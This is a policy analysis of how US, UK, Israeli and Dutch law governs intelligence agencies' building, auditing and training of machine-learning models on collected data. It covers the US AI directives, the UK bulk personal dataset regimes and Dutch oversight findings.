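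The 2023 expansion gave the director until 22 December 2024 to establish policies, several of which address the measurement problems described above. The policies must set conditions for monitoring models continuously and for retraining or retiring those that perform badly. They must cover how agencies set performance objectives and hold suppliers to them. They must also specify how to audit models "as necessary" and what kinds of documents auditors should receive. Other provisions cover minimum documentation for models that agencies buy and guidance on adapting models that someone else has trained. The director must review each policy every year.

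The audit provision comes closest to what an overseer needs, but Congress didn't say who must do the audits, so an agency employee would qualify. The words "as necessary" also leave open whether any particular model is audited, and the statute sets no error rate that models must meet. Congress's purpose was to speed up the adoption of AI, and oversight had to fit within that. An inspector could reasonably ask the director for the policies and the date of their last review.

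In December 2025 Congress added a requirement that every agency head "track and evaluate performance" of the AI that the agency buys or builds (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602*, 2025). The evaluation must cover efficacy, safety, fairness and lawfulness, among other qualities.

This is probably the most useful sentence in American law for someone reviewing one of these models. An inspector can ask to see the evaluation, and an agency that has none is violating a statute. But Congress didn't specify a method, a deadline or a recipient for the evaluation. An agency could argue that it had complied whether it tested its model on 3,000 held-out cases and had outsiders check the results, or just wrote two pages concluding that the model is trustworthy.

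The same provision requires the intelligence community's chief information officer to give agencies model contract terms on technical data rights, partly so that they depend less on suppliers' proprietary information. These terms may matter as much as the duty to evaluate, because an agency can't show an inspector documents that its supplier never handed over. However, the terms are only "for consideration", so agencies may decline to use them.

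### NSM-25 and its list of high-impact uses

The statute applies the same general duties to a tool for translating cables and a model for finding couriers. President Joe Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), signed in October 2024, came with a framework that sorted uses of AI by how much harm they could do.

That companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), applied to AI that formed part of a national security system, meaning the government computer systems used for intelligence, military and similar work. It had four parts, according to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*. Agencies had to identify prohibited and "high-impact" uses; apply minimum risk management standards to high-impact uses, including a risk assessment before deployment; catalogue and monitor those uses; and train staff and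 hold them accountable. Among other uses, the framework prohibited tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech.

The catalogue was potentially the most valuable part for an overseer, since an inspector can't ask for the file on a model they have never heard of. The framework bound agencies like any presidential instruction. It also carried the usual disclaimer that it created no right enforceable in court, and a later president could withdraw it unilaterally.

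### Directive 505

On 17 January 2025, three days before Biden left office, Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines signed Intelligence Community Directive 505. The directive, *Artificial Intelligence* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2025), binds the whole intelligence community and is the most detailed of these documents. It provides for a chief AI officer for the community and one in each agency, who sit together on a council.

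Suppose one of the agencies builds the missile-parts model. Under the directive, it has to enter the model in a central registry, assess its impact, and decide through a set process whether the model suits the intended use. Once analysts start using the model, the agency has to test for unexpected changes in performance, continuously or at an interval it chooses. Analysts must be able to challenge and reject the model's recommendations when appropriate, and they remain responsible for their conclusions. If the agency shares results that AI produced or substantially influenced, it has to tell the recipients, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent this. It also needs a procedure for reporting misuse, including anonymously "when appropriate".

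The agency must also conduct its own periodic audits of the model, and the results must be "reviewable and verifiable" by its own personnel. It can waive the minimum risk practices, but must report the waiver within three days to the intelligence community's chief AI officer, who makes it available to the civil liberties and privacy officer in the director's office. The privacy officer reports to the director on AI oversight at least once a year. The directive does not require the audits, waivers or reports to go to Congress, a court or an outside board.

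Even so, the directive is useful to an outside reviewer because it requires agencies to create records. A reviewer with a right of access can ask by name for a registry entry, an audit result, a list of waivers or an inventory of restricted uses. If an agency can't produce them, the reviewer can report that as a finding.

The directive still lacks some of what Congress wanted. Congress asked for minimum standards on documenting synthetic training data by December 2024. A few weeks after that deadline, Haines instructed the community's chief data officer to write them. The directive also does not list the documents that an auditor should receive, although separate guidance may do so. Most of its rules do not apply to free public AI tools that agencies use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else.

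The director's office later made technical amendments to reflect executive orders that Trump signed on 20 January 2025, including one that ended federal diversity programmes. The amended version keeps the officers, registry and audits. It still relies on NSM-25 for its list of restricted uses and its minimum practices, which became a problem when Trump withdrew that memorandum.

The directive also depends heavily on one official. The community's chief AI officer receives the waivers, designates the registry and writes much of the guidance. *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (Federal News Network, July 2026) reported that Haines had designated someone for the role, but that the post does not exist in statute and it was unclear whether anyone was doing the job. If the post is vacant, an agency that waives a safeguard has nobody to report the waiver to.

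### NSPM-11

Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI and orders agencies to make the most advanced commercial models broadly available to their staff. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a move from governance first to "speed of adoption first".

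Agencies must ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, that it operates lawfully, and that it undergoes testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Reliability is defined as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions", so a courier model that raised 4,400 false alarms every time it ran would count as reliable if the agency had required nothing better. Controllability is more useful to a reviewer because it means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when necessary. An agency that keeps no record of its model's results would struggle to show that it can do this.

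The memorandum also called for standard testing methods. The director of national intelligence and the defence secretary, acting through the head of the NSA, had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit them to two senior officials for review. The methods were then to be published "where appropriate". If they include measures of precision and recall, inspectors could use them as the benchmark that the statute lacks.

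The memorandum forbids agencies to develop or use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance activities. This adds little, since unlawful surveillance was already prohibited. The ban does not cover the harder cases for oversight, which are lawful ones where an agency has the authority to hold a bulk dataset and wants to score everyone in it. The memorandum also refers to the privacy of "American citizens", while US surveillance rules generally protect "U.S. persons", a category that includes permanent residents. Those rules still apply, so the narrower wording may change nothing in practice. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance.

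Much of the new material concerns suppliers. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year, which they report to two of the president's advisers. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicted that the memorandum's general policies would become contract requirements.

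Under the limits on suppliers, a company can't quietly update a model, so an inspector who tests it in March can be more confident that analysts were using the same version in February. But a supplier that believed an agency was misusing its model would also be unable to shut it off, which removes a possible check from outside government. The limits don't make suppliers disclose how their models work, and the memorandum doesn't require them to show anyone their weights or training data.

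Whether an earlier duty survived depends mostly on who imposed it. Trump could withdraw Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, but could not repeal a statute. The status of Directive 505 is less clear, because NSPM-11 also rescinds guidance "associated" with NSM-25. The directive probably still stands, since it cites two statutes and an older executive order as its legal basis, not NSM-25. However, the parts that borrow NSM-25's standards refer to rules that no longer exist.

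| Duty | Where it comes from | Position after 5 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate AI for performance, fairness and lawfulness | Statute of December 2025 | In force |
| Maintain policies on monitoring, retraining and audits | Section 3334m | In force |
| Register models, audit them and test for changes | Directive 505 | Probably in force until the director revises it |
| Assess impact and follow minimum risk practices | Directive 505, using NSM-25's standards | Uncertain |
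| Observe the list of prohibited uses, and catalogue high-impact ones | NSM-25's framework | Lapsed, though other laws may still forbid a given use |

Trump gave the White House budget director and an interagency committee 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a new policy on governing AI in national security systems. The policy is supposed to be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies, which have their own category of high-impact AI and minimum practices, so some of the lapsed duties could return. A classified annex was due on the same day, and each agency then had to bring its own policies into line.

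It is unclear whether any of these policies has appeared. The intelligence community's website still lists NSM-25's framework on the renamed index page, now as the "Framework to Advance SI Governance and Risk Management in National Security". Someone evidently updated the title more than three months after the president rescinded the document. The web editors may only have been following the renaming order, unaware of the rescission, but a reader could easily take the old rules to be current.

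The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented NSPM-11 as a way to give soldiers and intelligence staff the best AI while ensuring responsible use. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

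In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco welcomed the memorandum's call for updated military AI policies and more technical talent. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, written by two experts for the Council on Foreign Relations, found strengths and gaps in the memo and suggested next steps for Congress.

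EPIC and Rocco are partly addressing different questions. More technical staff and better testing would help agencies use AI competently, and might give inspectors someone to talk to who understands the model. But EPIC has the stronger case so far on what an overseer can hold an agency to, because the memorandum replaced a specific list of prohibited uses and a set of minimum practices with general commitments and a promise of further policy. A good replacement policy would weaken EPIC's criticism considerably.

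### Who can check compliance

Inspectors general are in the best position to use these rules. Federal law gives the intelligence community's inspector general direct access to agencies' records and staff, so the office doesn't need Directive 505 to give it access to the model registry. Inspector General Christopher Fox, quoted by Federal News Network, argued in June 2026 that oversight had suffered because the office lacks law enforcement authority. The House intelligence committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would grant that authority. It would help the office investigate deliberate misuse, such as an analyst running a former partner's phone number through a model, but would not help much in estimating a model's recall, which requires statisticians and time.

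Privacy and civil liberties officers see more of the process and see it earlier. They advise on guidance and safeguards, and the one in the director's office can read the waivers. But they are not overseers in the sense used here, because they work inside the chain of command, and an officer who objects to a model has to persuade the same leaders who want to use it.

The congressional intelligence committees authorise the agencies' budgets, call officials to testify and write the law. They get some of their information from notices that aren't specific to AI. An amendment in the act published by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025) requires the NSA to give Congress a summary of any action that significantly changes how much intelligence it collects on a foreign country, organisation or senior leader, and to explain the cause. If a new filter began discarding half of the useful traffic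 from one country and someone at the NSA noticed, the committees should learn about it this way.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would add to the current rules. The director would have to report any novel use of AI before an agency deploys it, which suggests that the committees can't currently count on hearing about a new kind of system before it is running. The director would also have to review how agencies use AI in choosing targets for lethal strikes, and set a policy for labelling the AI outputs used in those choices.

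The bills would also change the posts on which Directive 505 depends. The House version would create a chief AI officer for the whole community by statute, which would settle the doubt about that post. The Senate version would abolish the office of the community's chief data officer, whom Haines told to set standards for documenting training data. Unless someone else took over that work, auditors could lack an agreed description of the data used to train a model. House members also complained in their bill that a significant amount of intelligence spending does not appear in the budget documents they receive. If a project's spending is missing from those documents, a committee may not know that its model exists.

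The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits mostly in secret, rules on government requests under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Its judges can ask about a model if the answer bears on a request before them. But none of the AI rules described here requires an agency to tell the court about a model. Much of US agencies' collection abroad also takes place under a presidential order and never comes before the court.

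The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent body that Congress set up to examine whether counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties. In principle it is well suited to overseeing machine learning, because it can review a whole programme, publish its findings, and is legally entitled to the records it needs. Its remit would cover a model for finding terrorist couriers, but might not cover one for finding buyers of missile parts.

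The board has been unable to act as a board since early 2025. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). Four members were serving when Trump removed the Democrats in January 2025, which left only Beth Williams, a Republican. Two of the removed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A district judge ruled in May 2025 that the removals were unlawful, but in July the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, put the ruling on hold while it considered the case. The dispute was apparently still open in November 2026, when James (2026) argued for the board's independence in the Brennan Center for Justice's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

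LeBlanc told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the board can't issue its own guidance or reports without a quorum. A spokesperson said in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) that the board's staff can still publish under rules the full board adopted in October 2024. The article covered a report supporting the government's power under section 702 of the surveillance act to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, dismissed the report as the work of a former Trump appointee.

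Williams was the only member of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in April 2026, and the board's *Board Members* page listed Williams as a current member that spring. It is unclear whether anyone has joined since. The staff could in theory study machine learning, but they would have to do so without a bipartisan board to vote on the findings and without Felten, a computer scientist.

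## What did the UK's 2024 amendments change for bulk personal datasets?

British law regulates data more closely than the models trained on it. MI5, the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) and GCHQ need permission to keep a bulk personal dataset, whether they plan to search it for suspects or train a model on it. In 2024 Parliament made that permission easier to get for data that people have little reason to regard as private. It did so partly because the agencies wanted data to train models, and there is still disagreement about how much training data the easier route covers.

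### The 2016 rule and the case for a lighter one

Britain's agencies have used bulk personal datasets for more than a century, but the government did not acknowledge this until the Intelligence and Security Committee revealed it in March 2015. Part 7 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the country's main surveillance statute, then made it unlawful to keep or examine such a dataset without a warrant. A secretary of state must personally decide that the warrant is proportionate and necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting serious crime, or for economic interests linked to national security. A Judicial Commissioner must then approve that decision, a two-stage process known as the "double lock".

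A "specific" warrant covers one dataset, and a "class" warrant covers any dataset that fits a description. Agencies can't use a class warrant for health records, for datasets with a substantial proportion of sensitive personal data, or for "protected data", which broadly means the content of private communications and documents. Someone therefore has to check a dataset's contents before the agency knows which warrant it needs.

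In 2023 the government asked David Anderson, a barrister and member of the House of Lords, to review the Act. Anderson (2023), in *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, found the regime logical but cumbersome to use. Between 2018 and 2023, MI5 took a median of more than three months from identifying a dataset to getting a new class or specific warrant. Agency staff working beside soldiers overseas could not take a dataset from the military terminal in the same room without a warrant, although the soldiers did not need one.

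The double lock caused little of the delay. The agencies called it "reasonably efficient" and ranked it as the least of their problems. Most of the work came before it, in searching datasets for protected data, or after it, in meeting the rules on storage, access and record-keeping. MI5 hoped to halve the time by simplifying its own paperwork, but Anderson concluded that the basic structure could not improve much further unless Parliament changed the Act.

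Machine learning made the problem worse because developers often try one training set, find that the model does badly on some kinds of material, and swap in another. The agencies needed a warrant for public datasets that their commercial partners could swap freely. One standard source, text from billions of web pages, is too large and varied to check thoroughly for protected data. Anderson heard that talented data scientists were baffled at having to spend months obtaining warrants for ordinary open-source training data, and that delays could lead teams to train models on too little data.

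The review also gave two examples of what the agencies were building. GCHQ's researchers had used bulk personal datasets to train a search model that looks for key words in English and a foreign language at once, so that analysts can sort documents they can't read. MI5 described training detectors to find firearms in images, using pictures that analysts have labelled. Anderson wrote that agencies building models "are not interrogating the data to identify individual records of intelligence interest" but using the patterns in the dataset as a whole.

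The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty opposed any weakening of Part 7. They told Anderson that the existing safeguards were "minimal" and did not provide even basic protection. Privacy International argued that no technological change since 2016 had stopped Part 7 from working, and that the law needed stronger safeguards. Anderson agreed with Privacy International that most of the trends had been predictable when Parliament was planning the Act, but he thought the agencies had shown real harm to their operations, most strikingly at MI6.

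The government argued, in a passage Anderson quotes, that the volume of data had grown enormously, that cloud computing and commercial tools had made it easier to analyse, and that most data about human activity could now in theory be traced to real people. Part 7 had therefore come to cover datasets that nobody would once have considered personal. This last argument supports Privacy International at least as well as the government, because people have more to lose when an agency keeps an ordinary-looking dataset if it identifies them. The evidence of delay is much stronger, though it supports lighter preparation and handling rules better than it supports removing the minister's role.

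Anderson endorsed a lighter regime on the condition that a Judicial Commissioner approve which datasets, or classes of dataset, would qualify. Likely candidates included news articles, academic papers, company registers, podcasts and online encyclopaedias. MI5 and MI6 estimated that about 20% of their holdings would qualify, while GCHQ's estimate was closer to 8%.

### How Part 7A works

The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* added the lighter regime as Part 7A, in force since 14 October 2024. An agency can use it if the nature of a dataset is such that the people in it "could have no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy". Section 226A, which contains this test, requires the decision-maker to consider all the circumstances, and lists five factors in particular. The government's code of practice, *Bulk personal datasets* (2025), gives an example of data that might qualify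 under each:

- the nature of the data (a public telephone directory);
- how far the people concerned made it public or agreed to its publication (answers to a survey whose participants knew that the results would be published);
- how far it was published under editorial control or professional standards (news articles);
- how widely known it is (material disclosed and discussed in a court case);
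- how much others have already used it in public (a dataset that industry or academia uses widely, for instance in data science).

A dataset can satisfy one factor and still fail the test, or pass without satisfying any. Anderson had explained why one factor should not be enough, using the example of sensitive records that hackers steal and post in an obscure part of the dark web. The records are in a sense public, but the victims never agreed to their release and no editor reviewed them.

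Once an agency has decided that a dataset qualifies, it needs an "individual authorisation" to keep it. The head of the agency, or an official acting on the head's behalf, grants this. The official should normally be outside the applicant's line of management. Whoever grants the authorisation must consider it necessary for one of the agency's functions and proportionate. A minister's only role is to approve the agency's general arrangements for storing such data securely.

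A Judicial Commissioner then normally has to approve the authorisation before it takes effect, but reviews less than under Part 7. The commissioner examines only the agency's conclusion that the dataset passes the privacy test, applying the principles a court would use in judicial review. The agency itself decides necessity and proportionality. Its application has to set out the case for both, so the commissioner will see it, and the Act's general privacy duties still require the commissioner to consider such things as whether a less intrusive method would do. A commissioner who agreed that the dataset passed the privacy test but thought the agency did not need it would have only those general duties to rely on.

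The agency can avoid even this review by first obtaining a "category authorisation", which describes a type of dataset and needs a Judicial Commissioner's approval. For the next 12 months, the agency can authorise any dataset of that type itself, including datasets it acquires after the commissioner's approval. It may still ask for approval in novel or contentious cases.

The Act requires "any dataset" that falls within a category to meet the privacy test, so a commissioner can check a proposed category description by looking for a dataset that fits it but fails the test. "Images available online" fails because it would include stolen private photographs. Shortly before the regime began, IPCO reviewed some draft category applications and raised concerns about how the agencies had defined the categories. The final code requires an agency to explain why the types of dataset in a category meet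 the test, with reference to the relevant factors and all the circumstances. This goes further than *Bulk Personal Datasets*, the draft that the government sent to Parliament in October 2024.

Individual authorisations also last 12 months and are renewable. In urgent cases an agency can start without a commissioner's approval, and the commissioner then has three working days to decide. One of the code's examples is an imminent attempt to smuggle weapons by boat, where the agency may need to "rapidly develop the capability to identify" the vessel. An agency could therefore begin training a model before any judge had considered the data. If the commissioner refuses, the agency must stop as soon as it reasonably can, but what it has already done remains lawful. This does not settle whether the agency may keep a model it has finished training.

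### When sensitive data turns up

Part 7A allows an agency to accept a large dataset without checking all of it, which removes much of the delay that Anderson described. The code allows for a few records being more private than the rest. If the agency suspects this when it applies, it must say so, explain why it needs to keep those records, and propose any safeguards.

If someone later finds that part of the dataset is too private, the agency must stop using that part and treat the authorisation for it as cancelled. It must then delete those records or seek a Part 7 warrant for them. If the discovery changes the assessment of the whole dataset, the agency must cancel the entire authorisation and either delete the dataset or seek a Part 7 warrant for it.

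This safeguard works reasonably well for data that analysts read, because someone who finds medical notes in a file of supposedly public documents can report them. But a training program processes millions of records without flagging medical notes, and its developers may look at only a few hundred records. If 20,000 records in a training set of 20 million (0.1%) were private, a random check of 500 would have about a 61% chance of finding none of them. An inspector can ask how many records the developers sampled and what they found. Some respondents to a public consultation on the code asked what counts as a "small amount" of private data. The Home Office (2025) gave no figure in its published reply, *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*.

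### Does training a model make data less private?

The Act's five factors do not include how an agency intends to use the data. Anderson had raised intended use as a possible factor in 2023, but the agencies did not present a developed case for it, and the review took no position. Under the draft code, however, data that would not ordinarily qualify may come under Part 7A if the agency will use it solely for capability development, such as building and testing machine-learning models. An agency could then need a minister's warrant for analysts to search a dataset, but only an official's authorisation for engineers to train models on the same data.

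The argument for this is that training a program on a dataset intrudes less than searching it. A person may come under investigation when an analyst searches a million forum posts for their name, but a program can use the same posts to learn how people write in Farsi without anyone reading them. Parliament gave this argument some support in the Act by allowing a category authorisation to describe datasets by their intended use.

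The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Brian Leveson, accepted only part of this argument. In its report for 2024, his office (IPCO) agreed that how a dataset is used is relevant, but did not accept that training a model necessarily points to a low expectation of privacy. Depending on the model's purpose, IPCO wrote, training "might actually suggest the contrary". A Judicial Commissioner would have to be satisfied that any category authorisation for machine learning had appropriate limits.

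This seems the better reading. "Capability development" describes a stage of work, so a reviewer can learn very little from the term about what the finished tool will do. It covers both a translation model and a model that guesses people's religion from their posts. Many people would be indifferent to their posts being used for the translation model but would strongly object to their use for the other.

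The final code, published in June 2025, kept the passage on training essentially unchanged. An agency that relies on intended use must say so in its application and justify it. Leveson submitted the annual report to the prime minister about seven weeks later with the reservation still in it, so the two documents still differ in emphasis. The agencies must have regard to the code, but Judicial Commissioners apply the Act, and the code allows them to find that a particular use makes data more private.

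The consultation on the codes drew 19 responses, which the government published only in summary and without names. Some respondents questioned whether training data met the low-privacy test. The Home Office replied that how data is used is one of the relevant circumstances and that the code already requires agencies to justify relying on it, but did not explain why training should lower anyone's expectation of privacy. Others wanted the code to exclude medical records, social media data, and hacked or leaked datasets. The Home Office refused because a list would impose "unnecessary and arbitrary restrictions", but said that Part 7A should not be used for particularly sensitive information.

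The Home Office had also encouraged agencies to follow the draft codes from October 2024, before the consultation finished and before Parliament approved them. Leveson raised concerns about this but recognised that the government had strong operational reasons.

### An example: profile photographs for a face-matching model

Suppose GCHQ wants to train a face-matching model on 20 million public profile photographs that a company copied from a social network. The agency proposes to keep the photographs under Part 7A.

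The nature of the data is a difficult factor for GCHQ. A face is much harder to change than a telephone number, and a photograph may also reveal someone's age, ethnicity or religion. In the agency's favour, people chose these pictures to represent themselves to strangers, and the pictures are less private than those in a family album.

Most users uploaded their own picture and left it visible to everyone, which also supports the agency's case. The Act's list of factors includes whether people agreed to make the data public, but not whether they agreed to what others would do with it. However, some of the photographs will show friends or children who uploaded nothing. The editorial factor gives GCHQ no support, because nobody edited the collection as a newspaper would.

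The last two factors depend on the collection's history. If universities and companies have trained models on it for years, it closely resembles the code's example of a dataset in wide use. If the company copied the photographs last month, hardly anyone knows the collection exists, even though each profile is easy to find. Counting wide use against the people pictured is somewhat unfair, since they may have had no say in that either.

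GCHQ could add that no analyst will look anybody up in the collection. A commissioner could answer that the model's purpose is to recognise faces, and that someone who is happy for strangers to see a profile picture may still object to its being used to build a tool that identifies people in crowds. This objection would largely disappear if GCHQ wanted the same pictures to train a program that separates portraits from landscapes.

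A difficulty with the commissioner's answer is that section 226A concerns the privacy of the people in the dataset, while a face-matching model will mostly affect other people, whose faces it later scans. The code's guidance on proportionality also refers to people in the dataset. The people the model scans have to be protected by the Act's more general duty to consider the public interest in privacy, or by the rules that apply when the agency uses the model. The test for approving the training data may therefore barely address a commissioner's concerns about what the finished tool will do.

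A commissioner could reasonably accept the long-established research collection and refuse the newly copied one. After a refusal, GCHQ could ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to reconsider, and if that failed it could apply for a Part 7 warrant. If the commissioner had already approved a category such as "publicly available images for capability development", GCHQ could authorise either collection without asking the commissioner. A dataset authorised under a category limited to capability development cannot be used for anything else without separate authorisation, so analysts could not search the photographs for a suspect.

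### Datasets that stay with someone else

Part 7B tightened the 2016 Act by extending it to datasets that an agency can search but does not hold, such as another government department's immigration records. Anderson noted that IPCO had reviewed such arrangements in 2019 and recommended that the government consider bringing them under IPCO's oversight. Since April 2025, an agency has needed a warrant to examine these datasets, with the full double lock of approval by a Secretary of State and a Judicial Commissioner.

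| | Part 7 | Part 7A | Part 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Held by the agency | Held by the agency, with little or no expectation of privacy | Held by someone else and examined there |
| Who decides | Secretary of state | Agency head or another official | Secretary of state |
| What a Judicial Commissioner reviews | Necessity and proportionality | Whether the dataset passes the privacy test | Necessity and proportionality |
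| Normal duration | 12 months (six before the 2024 Act) | 12 months | 12 months |

An agency needs a Part 7B warrant only if it has arranged access directly with the holder and that access is not generally available. The code for Part 7B, *Intelligence services' use of third party bulk personal datasets* (2025), treats a service open to ordinary commercial customers as generally available. If the company in the example sold face searches to any business, GCHQ could apparently buy them on the same terms without a warrant. It would need one if the company gave it data that other customers could not get.

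Part 7B also does not apply when the holder's own employee examines the data and reports back. This could matter a good deal for machine learning. If a company ran a scoring model over its customers and sent an agency the 50 highest-scoring names, the agency would have no electronic access to the dataset, so it probably would not need a warrant under Part 7B. Other surveillance or data protection rules might still apply.

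A warrant application needs only a general description of the data, because the agency may not know exactly what the holder has. One warrant can cover several datasets, including some that do not yet exist. Before applying, the agency may make an initial inspection to judge whether the data is useful. The Act sets no time limit for the inspection, although the code says the agency should carry it out as soon as reasonably practicable. The agency may not use the data for investigations during the inspection.

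The harder problem for inspectors is auditing searches after they happen. An agency can log each query on its own systems, but when it searches someone else's, the log may be on the other party's computers or may not exist. IPCO warned that auditing this access might in many cases be "technically impossible or highly undesirable for operational security reasons", since the agencies do not want to leave a trail showing whom they are interested in. The code requires the agencies to consider what information about their searches is "reasonably available", and allows them to take engineering costs into account. They must be able to show the Commissioner what safeguards they chose for each kind of access.

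An inspector may therefore be able to confirm that a warrant exists and that staff had training, but not whom they searched for. The Act makes it a crime to examine such data deliberately while knowing that doing so is unnecessary or disproportionate, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove the offence without a record of the searches. An agency that wants to use a third party's data with a model could reduce this problem by keeping its own record of each query and result, where that is feasible.

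### What the agencies must record and report

Part 7A was in force for only the last 11 weeks of 2024, so IPCO's report for that year could cover little of its use. The report refers to what would happen "should any category authorisation be submitted" for machine learning, which suggests that IPCO had not received one when it wrote that passage.

More information exists, or soon should, but much of it will be secret. Each agency must keep counts of its applications, refusals and authorisations for the Commissioner, and a record of the datasets it holds under each category. The counts won't identify the models an agency has trained, but the applications must state what each dataset is for, so an inspector can start with those to find the models. Agency heads must also report to the secretary of state on the datasets they hold under Part 7A, and the secretary of state must tell the Intelligence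 and Security Committee about category authorisations. The first of these reports may cover up to two years, so the committee might not receive any figures until after October 2026.

IPCO promised to return to Part 7B in its report for 2025 and to keep the question of training under review. In early August 2026 its *Annual Reports* page still listed the report for 2024 as the latest.

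## What limits apply to training models on collected data?

Suppose an intelligence agency trains a translation model on ten million intercepted messages. A program processes every message, but no analyst searches for anyone. The people who wrote the messages might still ask whether the agency has used their personal data, and whether it must follow the same rules on access, retention and deletion as it would for a search.

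### Is training a use of the data?

Dutch, British and American rules all treat training a model on collected data as a use of that data, or come close to it. The Dutch rules on bulk datasets cover every use of the data after a service acquires it. In Britain, an agency needs permission to keep a bulk personal dataset whatever it plans to do with the data, and the dispute there is over whether a plan to train models makes the data less private. US guidance applies the ordinary privacy rules when an agency trains a model on information it has collected about Americans. Most of the disagreement is about how strict the rules for training should be.

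The main argument for lighter rules, in Britain and elsewhere, is that training a model does not put anyone under investigation. A translation model, for example, learns only a little from any one person's messages and would have learned nearly the same from someone else's.

Better models may also reduce later intrusion. If 2% of the messages a filter passes on are relevant, analysts must read 5,000 messages to find 100 relevant ones. If training raises the share to 10%, they need to read only 1,000, which means 4,000 fewer irrelevant messages. But this helps privacy only if the agency reads less. It could instead keep its analysts just as busy by running the filter over five times as much traffic.

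The main argument against lighter rules is that the agency is still handling the data. Engineers copy the records to another system, where they may stay for years and more people can reach them. Staff often read some of the records too, since they may have to label examples or check a sample for errors. The finished model may itself be a surveillance tool, and people may object to their messages being used to build it even if no analyst read them.

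### The Israeli language model

Israel's Unit 8200 has reportedly trained a model of this more worrying kind. In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported that the unit was building a large language model from millions of intercepted conversations. The magazine investigated jointly with Local Call and the Guardian. The intercepts included telephone calls and text messages, according to the Guardian's *Israel/OPT* (2025).

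Three unnamed Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed. One said it was trained on 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance of Palestinians. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who claimed to lead the project, told a 2024 conference in Tel Aviv that the team had tried to gather "all the data the State of Israel has ever had in Arabic".

The unit wanted intercepts because existing models handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects, and transcripts of everyday speech are scarce online. Calls that an analyst would ignore were "gold" for training, and one source gave the example of a caller telling someone to come outside because they are waiting by the school.

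Deletion rules usually depend on relevance, so an agency has to delete a message once it is no longer useful for an investigation. But if every message is useful for training a model, as an example of how people talk, a relevance rule no longer makes the agency delete anything.

There is also far too much text for anyone to check by reading. If all 100 billion words were speech at 150 words a minute, they would take about 11 million hours to play.

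+972 Magazine's sources expected the model to answer questions about specific individuals from large amounts of surveillance material. It was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the magazine could not establish whether the army had deployed it. The army did not answer specific questions, but said any use of technological tools went through "a rigorous process led by professionals".

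The sources also described smaller language models that the army already used to transcribe, translate and search intercepts. Two said these helped it find Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Intelligence sources said arrests had become significantly more frequent as a result. If they are right, better language tools led to more intrusion there. But their accounts are anonymous, and they concern a territory under military rule where, several of them said, vague suspicion is often enough for detention. They are weaker evidence about countries where an agency needs a judge's approval to act on a lead.

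### Dutch review report 84

The Netherlands has a more ordinary example of the same problem, and an overseer with full access has examined it. The CTIVD, the committee that reviews the country's civilian and military intelligence services (the AIVD and MIVD), adopted its report number 84, *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD*, on 11 June 2026. The report covers everything the services do with a bulk dataset after acquiring it, up to its destruction. It excludes how they acquire datasets, what they share with foreign services, and data from bulk cable interception, which has its own stricter rules.

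The committee did its own research in the services' systems. It read internal policies, requests for permission and the notifications the services must send it. It also questioned staff and checked how the services had handled a sample of datasets, weighted towards the riskier ones, at different stages. The report has no secret version or annex, and it includes every breach the committee found.

The committee considered the legal safeguards adequate and attributed most of the problems to how the services applied them. The services' use of bulk datasets had grown considerably, different departments kept them on different systems, and nobody had central control.

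| Stage | What the committee found | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a bulk dataset | Much depends on individual staff reporting it, and some datasets bypassed the process | Continuing risk |
| Removing unneeded data | A sample contained no prohibited data, such as records of health or religion | No breach found |
| Setting the level of access | Assessments were consistent, but the services sometimes treated data as public without proof | Mostly sound |
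| Enforcing access limits | Some staff could reach restricted datasets without valid permission | Unlawful |
| Logging access | Logs could not reliably show whether access was authorised | Lack of due care |
| Using data for "support" work | Departments did not apply the rules for bulk datasets | Unlawful |
| Reviewing whether to keep data | Some reviews were late or had not happened | Unlawful |
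| Destroying data | The MIVD held data with no valid end date, which it destroyed during the investigation | Unlawful |

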